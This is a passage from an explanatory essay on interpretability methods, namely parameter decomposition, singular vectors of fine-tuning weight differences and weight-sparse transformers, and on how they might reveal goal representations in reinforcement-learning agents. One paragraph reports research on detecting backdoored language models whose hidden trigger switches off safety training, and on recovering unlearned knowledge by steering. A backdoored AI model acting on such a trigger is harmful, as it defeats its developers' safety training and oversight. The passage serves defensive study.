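| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so the longest searches destroyed most of what the model does while weakening only parts rated as less than fully important. The researchers want more robustness than this but argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each push an output up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they usually shift it by about 0.3, but an adversary who keeps only those that push it up can shift it by about 5. The researchers don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

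They also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it does with a probability of 0.586. Six parts were enough to raise this to 0.895, but when the researchers searched for damaging masks, they found some that cut the probability to below 0.0005. When they selected parts with such masks in mind, they needed 150, and the probability could still fall to 0.443. A small set of weights that produces a behaviour can thus leave out most of the computation behind it.

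For "The prince lost", six parts were again enough to produce "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six parts, the model still predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. An agent's main goal could similarly be a default built into the weights, with only the exceptions marked in the activations. A search for a goal variable might then find only the exceptions.

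#### Editing one part

Each part reads one direction and writes another, so an experimenter can change its effect without changing what triggers it. The researchers edited a part that responds to the start of an emoticon to write strongly towards the letter o, so the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between making the change and leaving other text unaffected. Adapters trained on ten examples did better on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked, since the model had several parts devoted to emoticons.

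The equivalent edit in an agent would leave a part responding to coal within reach but change its output to promote drinking instead of mining. As with other weight edits, the informative test would be whether the agent's earlier steps towards coal also changed.

### What a scorer would look like in a decomposition

Suppose someone decomposed the weights of an agent that pursues cows or coal depending on a goal variable. If the agent had a separate scorer for each goal, one set of parts would be important when it pursued cows, reading information about cows and promoting actions that lead to them, and a different set would do the same for coal. The two sets might share little beyond the parts for vision and movement. If the agent had a shared scorer, most of the scoring parts would be important under both goals, and a few goal-specific parts would supply the goal variable they read.

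In a transformer, some of this might show up in attention. Leaving out the effect of distance, a head's attention from one position to another is a sum over pairs of parts:

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

Here c and c′ run over the parts of the query and key matrices, respectively, and $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the activations at the two positions. Like $s^{\top}B_{sg}\,g$, each term multiplies features of one input by features of the other. In the language model, one query part responds to verbs such as "is" but usually matters only when a matching key part responds to "it" or "there" earlier in the text. If a decision transformer holds its requested return at one position and its observation at another, pairs like this could show how the model combines them.

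An outcome weigher with fixed importances would be the hardest case to recognise. Suppose one row of weights adds 1 times the predicted cows to 0.2 times the predicted coal. The frequency term favours splitting this row into a part for cows and a part for coal, each needed only when its outcome is likely. These parts would look like two goal-specific links, although they take predictions as input rather than scenes. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to trace the parts' inputs back through the network and check whether those inputs change when an action's consequences change. Grouping parts that work together might help, but the Goodfire researchers rarely used their own grouping method, and they saw signs that some parts combined two unrelated functions.

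*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not test these predictions, because its experiments are on language models and toy networks rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests trying the method next on vision, multimodal and biological models. Agent size should not be the main obstacle in a small game, since Bush's Craftax agent has about a thirteenth as many weights as the language model. However, the importance network's published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it was used to explain.

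The choice of data would be a more serious problem. The method is trained on a set of inputs to identify which parts matter, so it could miss a preference that affects behaviour only in situations absent from that set. Researchers don't have to choose a behaviour in advance when they decompose the weights, but they still have to choose which situations the inputs cover.

The same paper suggests decomposing only the difference between a fine-tuned network and its original. Doing this for Bush's cow hunter might show whether fine-tuning strengthened existing parts or added new ones. If fine-tuning for cows and for coal changed the same few parts, and those parts took predicted outcomes as input, that would be much stronger evidence for a common evaluator than any overlap between lists of single weights.

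### Singular vectors of a weight difference

There is already a cheaper way to read such differences. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan applied singular value decomposition to the changes that fine-tuning makes in language models:

$$W_{ft} - W_{base} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

This also gives parts that each read one direction and write another, ordered by strength $\sigma_i$. It needs only the two sets of weights and a standard matrix calculation, with no training or examples of the new behaviour.

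Zhong and Raghunathan found that the strongest directions often corresponded to behaviours the model had just acquired. They monitored how closely the model's activations aligned with those directions. In models with a hidden trigger that switched off their safety training, this monitoring stopped up to 100 percent of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2 percent of ordinary inputs. In models trained to forget a topic, it detected questions about that topic with up to 95.42 percent accuracy, and steering along the directions could recover some of the supposedly forgotten information.

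For a retargeted agent, the leading directions would be natural candidates for what changed. Examining what the strongest ones read and write could help show whether fine-tuning had set a goal variable or strengthened a reflex, which we can't tell from the small size of an edit.

The directions can still mix goals. Suppose fine-tuning on two rewards adds a link from cows to attacking and a link from coal to mining, both with strength 3. Because the strengths are equal, the decomposition can return either those two separate links or a direction that responds to cows and coal together and promotes both attacking and mining. Singular vectors must also be at right angles to one another, even if the agent's goals are not. A large change in the weights may also have little effect on behaviour. Finally, the method needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, so it is better suited to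 finding what changed in a goal than to finding the goal an agent had from the start.

### Training with few weights

Researchers can force a network to use few connections from the beginning instead of untangling it after training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero, with only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it good at that task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss.

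One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, one channel detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Each connection is simple enough to follow by hand, and the copied type works much like a goal variable, since it selects which of two similar actions the network takes.

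The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Small game agents are well below that size, so the extra computation might be acceptable for an experiment on goals.

However, sparse training could also change whether an agent learns a shared scorer or separate links. Separate links need their own connections for each goal, so a strong limit on connections may make an agent more likely to learn a shared scorer. Csordás and colleagues' ordinary networks had learned addition twice, which a network with very few weights might not have the capacity to do. Finding a shared scorer in a sparse agent would show that reinforcement learning can produce one, but not that an ordinary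 agent such as Bush's has one.
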